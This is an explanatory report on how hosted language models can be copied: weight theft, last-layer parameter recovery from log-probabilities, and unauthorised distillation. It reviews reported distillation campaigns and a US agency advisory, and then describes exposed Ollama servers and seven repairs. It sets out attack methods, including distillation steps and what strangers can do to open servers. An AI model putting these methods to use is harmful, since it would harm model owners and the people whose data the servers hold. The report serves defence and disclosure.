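# Unsecured AI Model Endpoints: Reporting Flaws and Preventing Model Copying

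## What a hosted model exposes and how it can be copied

Most people who use a large language model use one that runs on a company's server. They reach it through an inference endpoint, a network address that accepts a prompt and returns the model's output. The endpoint's API (application programming interface) defines the requests it accepts and the data it returns. The server runs the model from a file of weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone who has that file and hardware that can load it can run the model.

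Model exfiltration means taking all or part of a model without its owner's permission. Someone may copy the file of weights (weight theft), calculate some of the model's internal numbers from what the API returns (parameter recovery), or train another model on its answers (unauthorised distillation). These methods require different access and yield different things, so a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another.

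Oxlode Marine, a company invented for this example, checks insurance claims for damaged cargo. It downloaded a free model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on twelve years of its own adjusters' decisions, and now sells access to insurance brokers. A hosting vendor runs the model on machines it rents from a cloud company, and Oxlode owns no servers itself.

### One request, from prompt to answer

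A broker's software sends a claim to the endpoint along with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The vendor's server checks the key and splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4.

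The server then runs the tokens through the weights, layer after layer. Near the end, this produces the hidden state, a list of numbers that is short compared with the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, it has 4,096 numbers. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a large table of weights to produce one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

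Suppose the next word of Oxlode's answer could be only one of three tokens, "pay", "query" or "refuse", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The server either draws one at random with those probabilities or takes the most likely one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next, and the broker sees only the finished text.

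Some APIs also return log-probabilities on request. These are the logarithms of those probabilities, which for the three tokens are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits, so a customer who has the log-probabilities also knows the logits, except for one constant added to all of them. Log-probabilities have legitimate uses. For example, Oxlode's brokers might send a claim to a human whenever "pay" and "refuse" are nearly equally likely. A setting called logit bias lets the customer raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens before softmax, for instance to keep a word out of the answers. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI allowed this for up to 300 tokens.

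Some models also write a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. Google typically gives users of its Gemini models only a summary of the trace, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

An operator can withhold all of these extras and return only text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers can still observe which answer follows which prompt, and that the owner used its data, computing and engineering to create this behaviour.

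### Where the weights sit

The weights never left the vendor's machines during that request. They are stored in a file and, while the model runs, are also held in the memory of graphics processors. At two bytes each, Oxlode's 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Oxlode's engineers can reach the file, since they uploaded it. The vendor's administrators can too, as can some staff at the cloud company, depending on how the vendor has set up its encryption. Anyone who steals these people's credentials can also reach it. A broker with an ordinary API key cannot, unless the server is misconfigured. Other copies usually exist besides the one in service, such as backups, half-trained versions and test copies on a developer's machine.

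Two break-ins at Fireworks AI in October 2026 show that the security of hosted models can depend on the vendor's staff credentials and suppliers. Fireworks runs models for more than 10,000 corporate customers. In the first incident, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts, and the company said the breach "impacted" "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of them, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In the second, intruders broke into an outside cloud provider and from there reached Fireworks' development machines, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The word "impacted" leaves open whether anyone took a usable model. Rules about what customers may send to an endpoint would not have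 stopped either break-in.

### Three routes to a copy

A thief who copies the model file gets an exact copy of the model and can run it offline, fine-tune it further, sell it or publish it. The thief needs access to the storage or the machines, but does not need to send the model any prompts. Oxlode might not notice for some time, because it would still have its own copy and its service would run as before. Changing the passwords afterwards would not recover the stolen copy. SiliconANGLE reports a healthcare case in which extortionists took an organisation's private model and its drug research, and demanded money for not releasing them.

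Parameter recovery needs only an account with an API that returns log-probabilities or accepts logit bias, but it yields far less. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries, which confirmed that their hidden states were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers long. The method uses a regularity in the logits that arises because the hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the length of the hidden state, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

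The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA it holds 4,096 times 32,000 numbers, about 131 million, or roughly 2 per cent of the total. In the 65-billion version the share is about 0.4 per cent. Someone who copies only this layer can't run the model, so the owner keeps sole use of it. The copier mostly learns about the design, since the length of the hidden state often goes along with a model's overall size, which developers tend to keep secret.

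Researchers have copied simpler models more completely. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, cites a near-exact reconstruction of one kind of multi-layer network from a few thousand queries, and warns that recovered internals make later attacks easier. Carlini and colleagues argue that such methods do not carry over to commercial language models, because these models are orders of magnitude larger and contain components, such as attention, that the methods cannot handle. The methods also require changing inputs by tiny amounts, which is not possible with tokens. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, likewise judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

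The danger is smaller still for Oxlode, because it built on a published model whose dimensions anyone can look up. But if a firm adds a private last layer to a public model, that layer may be the firm's only secret, and Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which researchers extracted such a layer.

Distillation starts from the same kind of account and can work without log-probabilities. It trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Zhao and colleagues describe three steps: writing prompts that cover the wanted abilities, recording the teacher's answers, and training the student to match them as closely as possible. The student can be a model that has already been trained. In one set of experiments, Liu and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion weights as the teacher and an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights as the student. Their standard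 limit was 1,000 queries, and their largest was 10,000.

The result is a different model with different weights, often much smaller, that behaves like its teacher on the kinds of task the prompts covered. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims, accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy performs as well as the original on some type of task, while a copy with fidelity gives the same output as the original on every input. A competitor of Oxlode would need only accuracy on cargo claims, and would not care whether its student reproduced the teacher's mistakes or its way of writing poems. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives a similar example, in which a commercial rival queries a custom model for financial data analysis to build a competing product. A student can also surpass its teacher, as in an imitation attack that Zhao and colleagues cite.

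After unauthorised distillation, Oxlode has lost its lead, even though nobody else has its model file. Twelve years of adjusters' judgement went into the model's answers, and someone who paid for a few thousand queries now has some of that judgement in their own model. This loss is harder to detect and prove than theft of the file, because each query may look like a broker asking about a claim.

### Open weights, closed weights and permission

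The free model that Oxlode began with is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights for download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets the public use the model only through an API or an app. Developers of open-weight models can still keep the training data and code private, and the licence may set conditions on use, but they cannot recall the weights or see what people do with them on their own machines. Chinese developers in particular have adopted open-weight release, and researchers say that this is narrowing the capability gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

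There is no reason to steal weights that anyone may download. But many open-weight models also run behind endpoints, where the owner may have private fine-tuning to protect, as well as customer data and its computing bill. Oxlode's model is a private fine-tuned version of a public base model, and a thief would want the fine-tuned version.

Distillation can also be legitimate or unauthorised, depending on whether the model's owner permits it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate training method, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The same post accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Anthropic's Claude models in breach of its terms. Google sells distillation as a cloud service but forbids distillation of Gemini without permission. Oxlode could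 legitimately train a small student on its own model's answers so that adjusters can use it on a ship without a connection. A broker who did the same thing against Oxlode's terms would be carrying out unauthorised distillation.

The hard questions are what counts as permission and what follows from its absence. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes unauthorised distillation as effectively a form of intellectual property theft, but the group is an interested party, and a breach of terms of service is not automatically theft in law. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune* about Anthropic's accusations, describes a years-old global debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

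### Stolen computing and leaked prompts

News reports about AI break-ins often confuse model copying with two other harms. One is the use of somebody else's model access or hardware, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) calls LLMjacking. The intruder steals a key or a cloud login, runs prompts or resells the access, and leaves the victim with the bill. Greig quotes findings from Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant of fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off the access. The intruder gets answers and computing time, but not the model. Sometimes the victim's own model is not involved. SiliconANGLE describes suspected activity by an allegedly China-linked group that installed open-weight models inside hacked cloud accounts, where the companies that sell API access could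 not monitor its prompts.

The other harm is leakage of what users typed and of the keys to their accounts. Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Notion warned after the October breaches that intruders had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of its customers' workspaces, most of which could not be tied to a particular customer. Such leaks harm users, whereas Google Threat Intelligence Group considers that distillation does not typically put average users at risk and instead endangers developers and service providers.

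These harms can lead to copying. Someone with a stolen key can save the model's answers and train a student model on them, and a leaked administrator's password may open the storage where the weights are kept. Zhao and colleagues also use "model extraction" for recovering training examples or hidden instructions from a model's answers, which can do real damage but does not produce a working copy of the model.

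### Who has to act

Suppose a stranger discovers that anyone can download Oxlode's weights from the vendor's server. The stranger, called the finder, has to decide how far to test the flaw and whom to tell. If the cause is a bug in the serving program, only the program's maintainer can fix it for all its users, and the maintainer may be a few volunteers who have never heard of Oxlode. The vendor is the operator because it runs the endpoint. It can take the server offline within minutes, install the fix later, and check its logs for earlier visitors.

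Oxlode shares the role of model developer with whoever published the base model. The publisher has little to do in this case, since its weights were already public. Oxlode has to work out what it has lost and what to tell its brokers. Regulators can demand notice of a breach or punish carelessness, but they may first have to decide which of several companies in several countries was responsible.

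One organisation often fills more than one of these roles. OpenAI and Google both develop their models and operate the endpoints, which made matters simpler for Carlini and colleagues. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable, got OpenAI's approval before extracting its last layers, and deleted the data afterwards. Both companies then changed their APIs. News travels more slowly through a chain of suppliers. The second Fireworks intrusion reached the company's machines on 24 October. Notion says it first heard of an incident on 2 November, and that Fireworks told it only on 6 November that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data.

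## How much copying has been reported and how good the evidence is

Most published figures on model copying concern distillation, and they come from companies that sell access to the teacher models. These companies hold the logs, so nobody else can count the prompts. They also compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic, which has published the most detail, uses its findings to argue for US export controls on advanced chips.

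### What the model owners reported

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

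The average is about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without trying to copy the model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and says the developers got in through proxy resellers, which sell access through accounts they control and so hide who the user is. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with those of unrelated customers. If the total of 24,000 accounts includes that network, it mostly reflects the size of one reseller's business.

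MiniMax's prompts focused on coding and using software tools. Moonshot's also covered data analysis, vision and operating a computer, and in a later phase Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning step by step, grade answers against a marking scheme, and produce versions of politically sensitive queries that would pass Chinese censorship.

Anthropic says it identified each developer "with high confidence" from network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic used the metadata to trace requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released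 a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This is fairly good evidence of who sent the prompts. Staff at an AI company might use Claude for everyday programming, in breach of Anthropic's rules, but they would have little reason to send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The evidence of what happened to the answers is weaker. Anthropic published totals and descriptions but no logs, so outsiders can't check its attribution for themselves.

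Google Threat Intelligence Group described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts in the same month. Whoever ran it tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google inferred from the range of questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected Gemini's reasoning traces, but it did not name who was responsible. It reported extraction attempts by private companies and researchers worldwide, but saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

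OpenAI made its complaint that February in a memorandum to Congress. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed firms based in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives figures for Google's and Anthropic's complaints but none for OpenAI's. OpenAI's complaint therefore supports the view that copying is common but does little to show how common it is.

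### What three US agencies allege

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…*, a joint advisory. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They say the companies sent requests through official APIs, cloud providers and resellers in ways that hid where the requests came from.

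For each company, the agencies list the American models it used and usually the abilities it wanted. They say Alibaba, for example, used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its own models' software engineering and customer-service dialogue. They say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development as well as for distillation. The agencies also advise American companies on monitoring accounts and altering the answers sent to suspected copiers.

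The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Their company-by-company account includes no logs or samples of training data, and no comparison of models trained with and without answers from American models. The agencies may have intelligence that would show whether the claim is true, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they haven't seen.

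Some of the advisory probably repeats what Anthropic had already published. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes two such details: MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and industry disclosures of reseller networks with tens of thousands of accounts. Lawfare quotes an April White House memorandum that also includes the phrase "tens of thousands". These figures appear in three places but may all come from one company's logs. The lists of OpenAI, Google and xAI models must have come from somewhere else, though, perhaps from those companies.

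The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state's role, saying the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". As SecureWorld points out, they present no direct evidence that the government directed or coordinated the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes a little further, describing a practice that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct.

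The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report presented the figure as the cost of the final training run and expressly excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that many people took it as the full cost of developing the model, but they do not estimate what the distilled data was worth.

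### Teachers that came out after their students

Several of the pairings in the advisory are impossible if the names are taken literally, because the student would have had to learn from a teacher that did not exist yet.

| Student | First release | Listed teachers that came out later |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews (April), Claude Sonnet 4 (May), Grok 4 (July), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |
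| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | None; the agencies tie it to GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | By late July 2026 | None; the agencies tie it to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |

At least eight of the twelve teacher models listed for DeepSeek were released after R1. The agencies date this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but three of the listed models, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were not released until August and September 2025.

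The most likely explanation is that the agencies use "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 throughout that year, and it could have trained those on outputs from most of the listed teacher models. MiniMax likewise released updates to M2 after Gemini 3 Pro came out. This would make most of the pairings possible, but it would not explain the dates given for DeepSeek's campaign.

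The difference matters because many people concluded from the original R1 that a Chinese company could match American models cheaply. Of the listed teachers, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a small GPT-4 variant were available in time to help train R1. The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, which was the obvious model to learn step-by-step reasoning from in late 2024. DeepSeek may still have used o1, but nothing in the advisory suggests that it did.

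Moonshot's list has different problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence allowing almost any use, so nobody needed a fraudulent account to learn from it. It also lists both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for one Google model. These look like mistakes from merging several lists. They are a reason not to treat the list's detail as a sign of accuracy, but they don't show that the main allegation is false.

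The claim about Kimi K3 could be true, but the timing is tight. The website Virtual Uncle dates the launch of Fable 5 to 9 June 2026 and the government's ban to 12 June. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) confirms that export controls led Anthropic to shut off access for everyone that month. By late July Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, which the German broadcaster DW described as a rival to Fable 5 on key benchmarks. A developer can add new answers late in training, and MiniMax's quick switch shows how fast a company can start collecting them. Still, Moonshot would have had to collect what the agencies call "significant" data from Fable 5 in those few days, or after Anthropic restored access. The timing is not a problem for StepFun's list, since all the teacher models on it had come out by December 2025, within the period the agencies give.

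### How the accused have replied

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In talks in July, Chinese officials had instead defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026).

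The agencies accept that point. The American complaint is about permission and the use of false accounts, which this defence does not address. The defence is stronger as a charge of double standards. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. Anyone who thinks an AI company may learn from a novelist's published books without asking has to explain why a rival may not learn from answers it has paid for. One possible explanation is that the rival agreed to terms forbidding it, or lied about who it was to get an account.

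DeepSeek had answered an earlier charge of copying in exchanges with the referees of its R1 paper, which the journal Nature published in September 2025. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. This denial covers only R1 and OpenAI, and leaves open what DeepSeek did later with Claude. The researchers also acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have contained some AI-written text, so a model that sounds like ChatGPT, or even gives its name as ChatGPT, may have learned to do so from public web pages.

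### What a count of exchanges leaves out

If DeepSeek did send Claude 150,000 prompts, that would be a tiny amount of text beside the 14.8 trillion tokens on which it first trained V3. Even the "billions of tokens" that the agencies attribute to all six companies would be less than a thousandth of that, if they mean a few billion. But developers teach a model how to reason and follow instructions in later stages that need far less data. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced mostly with R1, which gave them much of R1's reasoning ability. Liu and colleagues used at most 10,000 queries in their experiments. So 150,000 good answers could matter a great deal, and possibly more than 13 million poor or repetitive ones.

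Exchanges also vary in content. A long coding session may give the student thousands of tokens to imitate. When Claude grades an answer, it may return only a score. The developer can use such scores in reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many answers and training makes its own high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic also describes prompts that ask Claude to invent tasks for this kind of training, which the student has to solve itself. A coding session, a grade and an invented task would each count as one exchange in a log.

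An owner's log of exchanges can overstate copying because some exchanges transfer nothing. Google logged more than 100,000 prompts seeking reasoning traces, but if its defences worked, the sender did not get the traces. MiniMax's engineers presumably sent some of their prompts to Claude Code because they wanted working software. A developer may also discard most of the answers it collects because they are wrong or too similar. The log can also understate copying, because it excludes any copying the owner failed to detect and anything the developer got from other companies' models.

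Even a full record of the answers used in training would not show how much difference they made. Suppose a rival of Oxlode, the invented cargo-claims company, trains a student on 50,000 of Oxlode's answers, and the student's agreement with human adjusters rises from 70 to 84 per cent. If another copy of the same starting model, trained for the same length of time on the rival's own old claim files, reaches 81 per cent, then only three points of the 14-point gain depended on Oxlode's answers.

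Researchers call this kind of comparison an ablation. A developer could run one on its own models, and a court or regulator with access to the training data could order one. Outsiders have weaker evidence, such as whether a model improved sharply on the skills its developer's prompts had targeted but not on others. Even that improvement could have another cause, because a company collecting coding answers probably has its own engineers working on coding too. Just Security, a publication on law and policy, says that the gain from a distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the ability targeted, the design of the model and how well the developer can fit the data into its own training.

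### How far distillation explains the narrowing gap

The best evidence that the practice is widespread comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had used output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence. People who describe their own methods in a patent or paper have no obvious motive to falsely claim that they used American models. But military researchers' methods may differ from those of commercial developers such as Moonshot, and a paper that mentions Claude's answers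 doesn't show that a leading commercial model depends on them.

Reuters found disagreement about how much distillation has contributed to the progress of Chinese models. An unnamed US official said Washington sees it as the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic says the progress of the developers it accused depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but publishes no measurement. The public evidence better fits the view that distillation is one factor among several, because nobody has published the kind of comparison needed to show that it is the main reason. That could change if a developer's training records became public.

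The performance gap between American and foreign models is hard to interpret. In June 2026, Axios reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Z.AI's GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cost roughly five times as much. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillation lets foreign companies cheaply release models that "appear to match" American ones, according to Axios. A model trained on another model's answers to benchmark-like questions may well do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, so some of the narrowing could be superficial. Price also depends on a model's size, how efficiently it runs and how much profit its developer wants.

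The disagreement affects how people judge the limits on chip exports. Reuters points out that distillation could undercut the limits, since Chinese developers can build on American models instead of doing all the work with their own scarce chips. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that people are wrong to take fast Chinese progress as a sign that the limits have failed, because much of that progress came from American models. It adds that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so the limits restrict that too. Both arguments are weaker if Chinese developers owe most of their progress to their own research.

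Cutting off Chinese developers' access to new American models would test this better than another count of prompts. If Chinese models then fell behind, that would support the Washington official's claim. The shutdown of Fable 5 came close to this test, but Moonshot could still have used answers saved from Fable 5's first days and from older models. Anthropic had also put Fable 5 back on sale by September.

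## Finding and closing endpoints that anyone can reach

The companies that made those accusations require an account and a key before anyone can send a prompt. Many smaller operators run endpoints that accept prompts from anyone who finds the address, and changing a single setting can be enough to expose an endpoint this way.

### How one setting opens a server

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers by SentinelLABS with the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that changing one setting makes it accept requests from other computers too. A home router may still keep strangers out, but a rented cloud machine often has a public address, so anyone on the internet can use Ollama there unless a firewall blocks the connection.

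People have ordinary reasons to change the setting. Suppose an engineer at Oxlode, the invented cargo-claims company, copies its private model to a rented machine so that a colleague in another office can try it. The colleague can't connect until the engineer changes the setting. Ollama itself doesn't require a password, so strangers can now use the model too.

Besides sending prompts, anyone who can reach an unsecured Ollama server can install new models, delete existing ones, and create a version of a model with different standing instructions, according to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* in the security newsletter insecurestack. A test on the author's own machine confirmed that Ollama deletes a model without requiring credentials. If someone changed the instructions of Oxlode's model to favour paying claims, the engineer might not notice for weeks. Tenable, which sells a vulnerability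 scanner, rates unauthenticated Ollama access 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale.

### Why the counts range from 1,100 to 300,000

A server is reachable if it sends any reply to a stranger. A reachable server may have no model to run, or may require a password before running one. Published counts of "exposed" servers mix these conditions and cover very different lengths of time.

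Cisco searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 1,139 reachable Ollama servers. It sent each one a trivial test prompt, and 214 answered correctly without asking for credentials. The others replied but had no model loaded. In April 2026, insecurestack searched Shodan and found more than 25,000 Ollama servers. SentinelLABS and Censys ran their own scans for 293 days and recorded 175,108 different hosts.

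| Count | Period | Reachable hosts | Evidence that they served models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 | 214 answered a test prompt |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | 8–12% of 254 hosts sampled in the EU had a model in memory |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | 175,108 | Hosts listed their models, but the study gives no number that answered prompts |

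According to insecurestack, the number of open servers grew 22-fold in seven months, too much to be explained by improvements in Shodan's indexing. But Cisco and insecurestack searched differently. Cisco looked for servers on Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which a program listens) with the word "Ollama" in their greeting, while insecurestack used Shodan's own product label. Cisco acknowledged that its method would miss servers on other ports and servers that Shodan had not indexed or had mislabelled.

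SentinelLABS's figures also suggest that most of the 25,000 were already there in 2025. Its scans produced 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If the scans recorded each reachable host about once a day, about that many hosts were open on an average day. The hosts that stayed up longest fit this reading, since they averaged about 240 observations each. So Cisco's narrow search probably accounts for most of the apparent growth.

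The total of 175,108 is much larger because it includes every host that was open at any time in almost ten months. About 63,000 of them (36 per cent) appeared in the scans only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations. Home internet providers also sometimes change their customers' addresses, so if hosts were identified by address, some machines may have been counted several times.

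The security company Cyera has estimated 300,000 exposed servers. This estimate is hard to reconcile with about 25,000 on a given day unless it covers a long period or includes many servers that the other searches missed. The daily figure and the persistent core are a better starting point for planning a clean-up, because many of the other hosts will have disappeared before a warning arrives.

The share of servers that are serving models is less certain. The 8 to 12 per cent in insecurestack's sample represents only 20 to 30 servers and measures use at one moment. Ollama can load an installed model when a request names it, so a server with no model in memory may still respond to a stranger's prompt within seconds. The empty servers Cisco found are also open to misuse, because a stranger can install a model and run it there.

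### What strangers can take

SentinelLABS found that the most common models on these servers were from the open-weight Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, so owners usually lose computing power, not the weights. Most of the servers are probably modest, because models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common size and 72 per cent of the formats in use were 4-bit, which store each weight in about a quarter of the usual space. But SentinelLABS also found 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87 per cent of the time on average, which would suit someone reselling a steady service.

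Some owners could also lose data. About 48 per cent of hosts advertised tool calling, meaning the model can ask other software to run code or fetch documents. SentinelLABS considers this, combined with missing passwords, the most severe risk it found, because a stranger might be able to get configuration files or keys just by asking for them. The figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama's label shows only that a model can write such requests. Separate software has to carry them out, and a scan of the model server doesn't show whether any is connected. Strangers could also exploit bugs in an open server's serving program, such as a memory flaw in Ollama.

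A minority of owners run models of their own that could be copied, but nobody has measured how many. Cisco found what appeared to be self-trained or customised models among the rarest model names, and some of the names were enough to identify the company or person running them. Oxlode's copy would fall into this group. Ollama's API can upload an installed model to an online store, so a server that gives every caller full access may let them copy the model file as well as query it.

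Honeypots, decoy servers that record whoever connects, show that strangers do look for these servers. GreyNoise, which runs honeypots, reported in *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026) that its Ollama decoys recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of these (88 per cent) in eleven days. Whoever used them sent harmless questions to find out which model would answer, apparently looking for misconfigured servers that passed prompts on to commercial models at the owner's expense. Because so many sessions came from two addresses, the total shows persistent scanning but is a poor guide to how many people were doing it.

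Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) connected similar scanning to resale. Pillar's decoys recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. The company describes a chain in which one party finds open endpoints, another tests them, and a website sells discounted access to models. The link between the scanners and the website is Pillar's own attribution, and decoys can't show how many real servers supplied the website. Both companies also sell protection against such attacks. Still, an owner should assume that someone will find an open server, probably soon.

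### Seven repairs and how to check them

Cisco recommends several of these repairs, and none is specific to AI. The order matters because the first takes minutes and removes most of the danger.

1. Set the server to listen only on its own machine again. Colleagues elsewhere can connect through a VPN, a private encrypted network. To check, someone should request the list of models from an outside connection, such as a phone that isn't on the office network, and get no reply. The same test on the server itself proves nothing, because it would succeed either way.

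2. If outsiders need access, require a key. The operator can put a reverse proxy, a program that receives each request first and checks its credentials, in front of Ollama. A request with no key and a request with a wrong key should both produce a refusal (code 401 or 403). The tester should then try to reach Ollama directly, since a proxy is useless if callers can go around it.

3. Separate the right to run a model from the rights to change and export it. A broker's key should let the broker send claims to Oxlode's model and do nothing else. The check is to install a worthless dummy model and try to delete it and export it with a broker's key. Both attempts should fail.

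4. Limit outbound traffic, meaning both where the server can send data and how fast. The operator can test this with a dummy file as large as the model, sent to outside storage that the company controls. The transfer should stop or slow to a crawl, and someone should receive an alert.

5. Replace keys on a schedule, and immediately when an employee or contractor leaves. The old key should then stop working, so the check is to try it. Issuing a new key without cancelling the old one achieves nothing.

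6. Log which key made each request, when, and how much data went out. One person should send a marked test request and another should find it in the log, including a request that the server refused.

7. Keep an inventory of endpoints, with a named person responsible for each. The operator should regularly compare it with an outside scan of its own addresses and with its cloud bills. Oxlode's engineer would never have put the demonstration machine on a list, but it would show up on a bill.

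Cisco also suggests moving Ollama off its usual port and removing text that identifies the program. These changes will defeat the simplest scans, but they do nothing to stop someone who finds the server anyway, and they may hide the server from the owner's own searches.

### Guarding the file of weights

Outbound limits deserve more attention from small operators, because a model is far larger than its answers. Oxlode's file is 16 gigabytes, while a 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes. A server limited to sending 100 kilobytes a second can still deliver about 30 such answers every second, but copying the file would take almost two days. At the same rate, copying a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take about 230 days.

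An intruder who controls the machine could compress Oxlode's model to a 4-bit format first, which would cut the time to about 11 hours. The limit thus gives a small company one night to notice the theft. It protects the largest models much better, provided that the thief can't get the model out another way, such as by copying a backup stored somewhere without the limit.

Anthropic uses outbound limits as one of ten controls on its model weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the company's report. Two people must approve access to the weights. Staff need hardware security keys and authorised devices, and those with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Machines run only approved programs. Other controls restrict where in the cloud the company stores files, divide its network, and reject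 sensitive operations from unapproved locations. A central system monitors for unusual activity.

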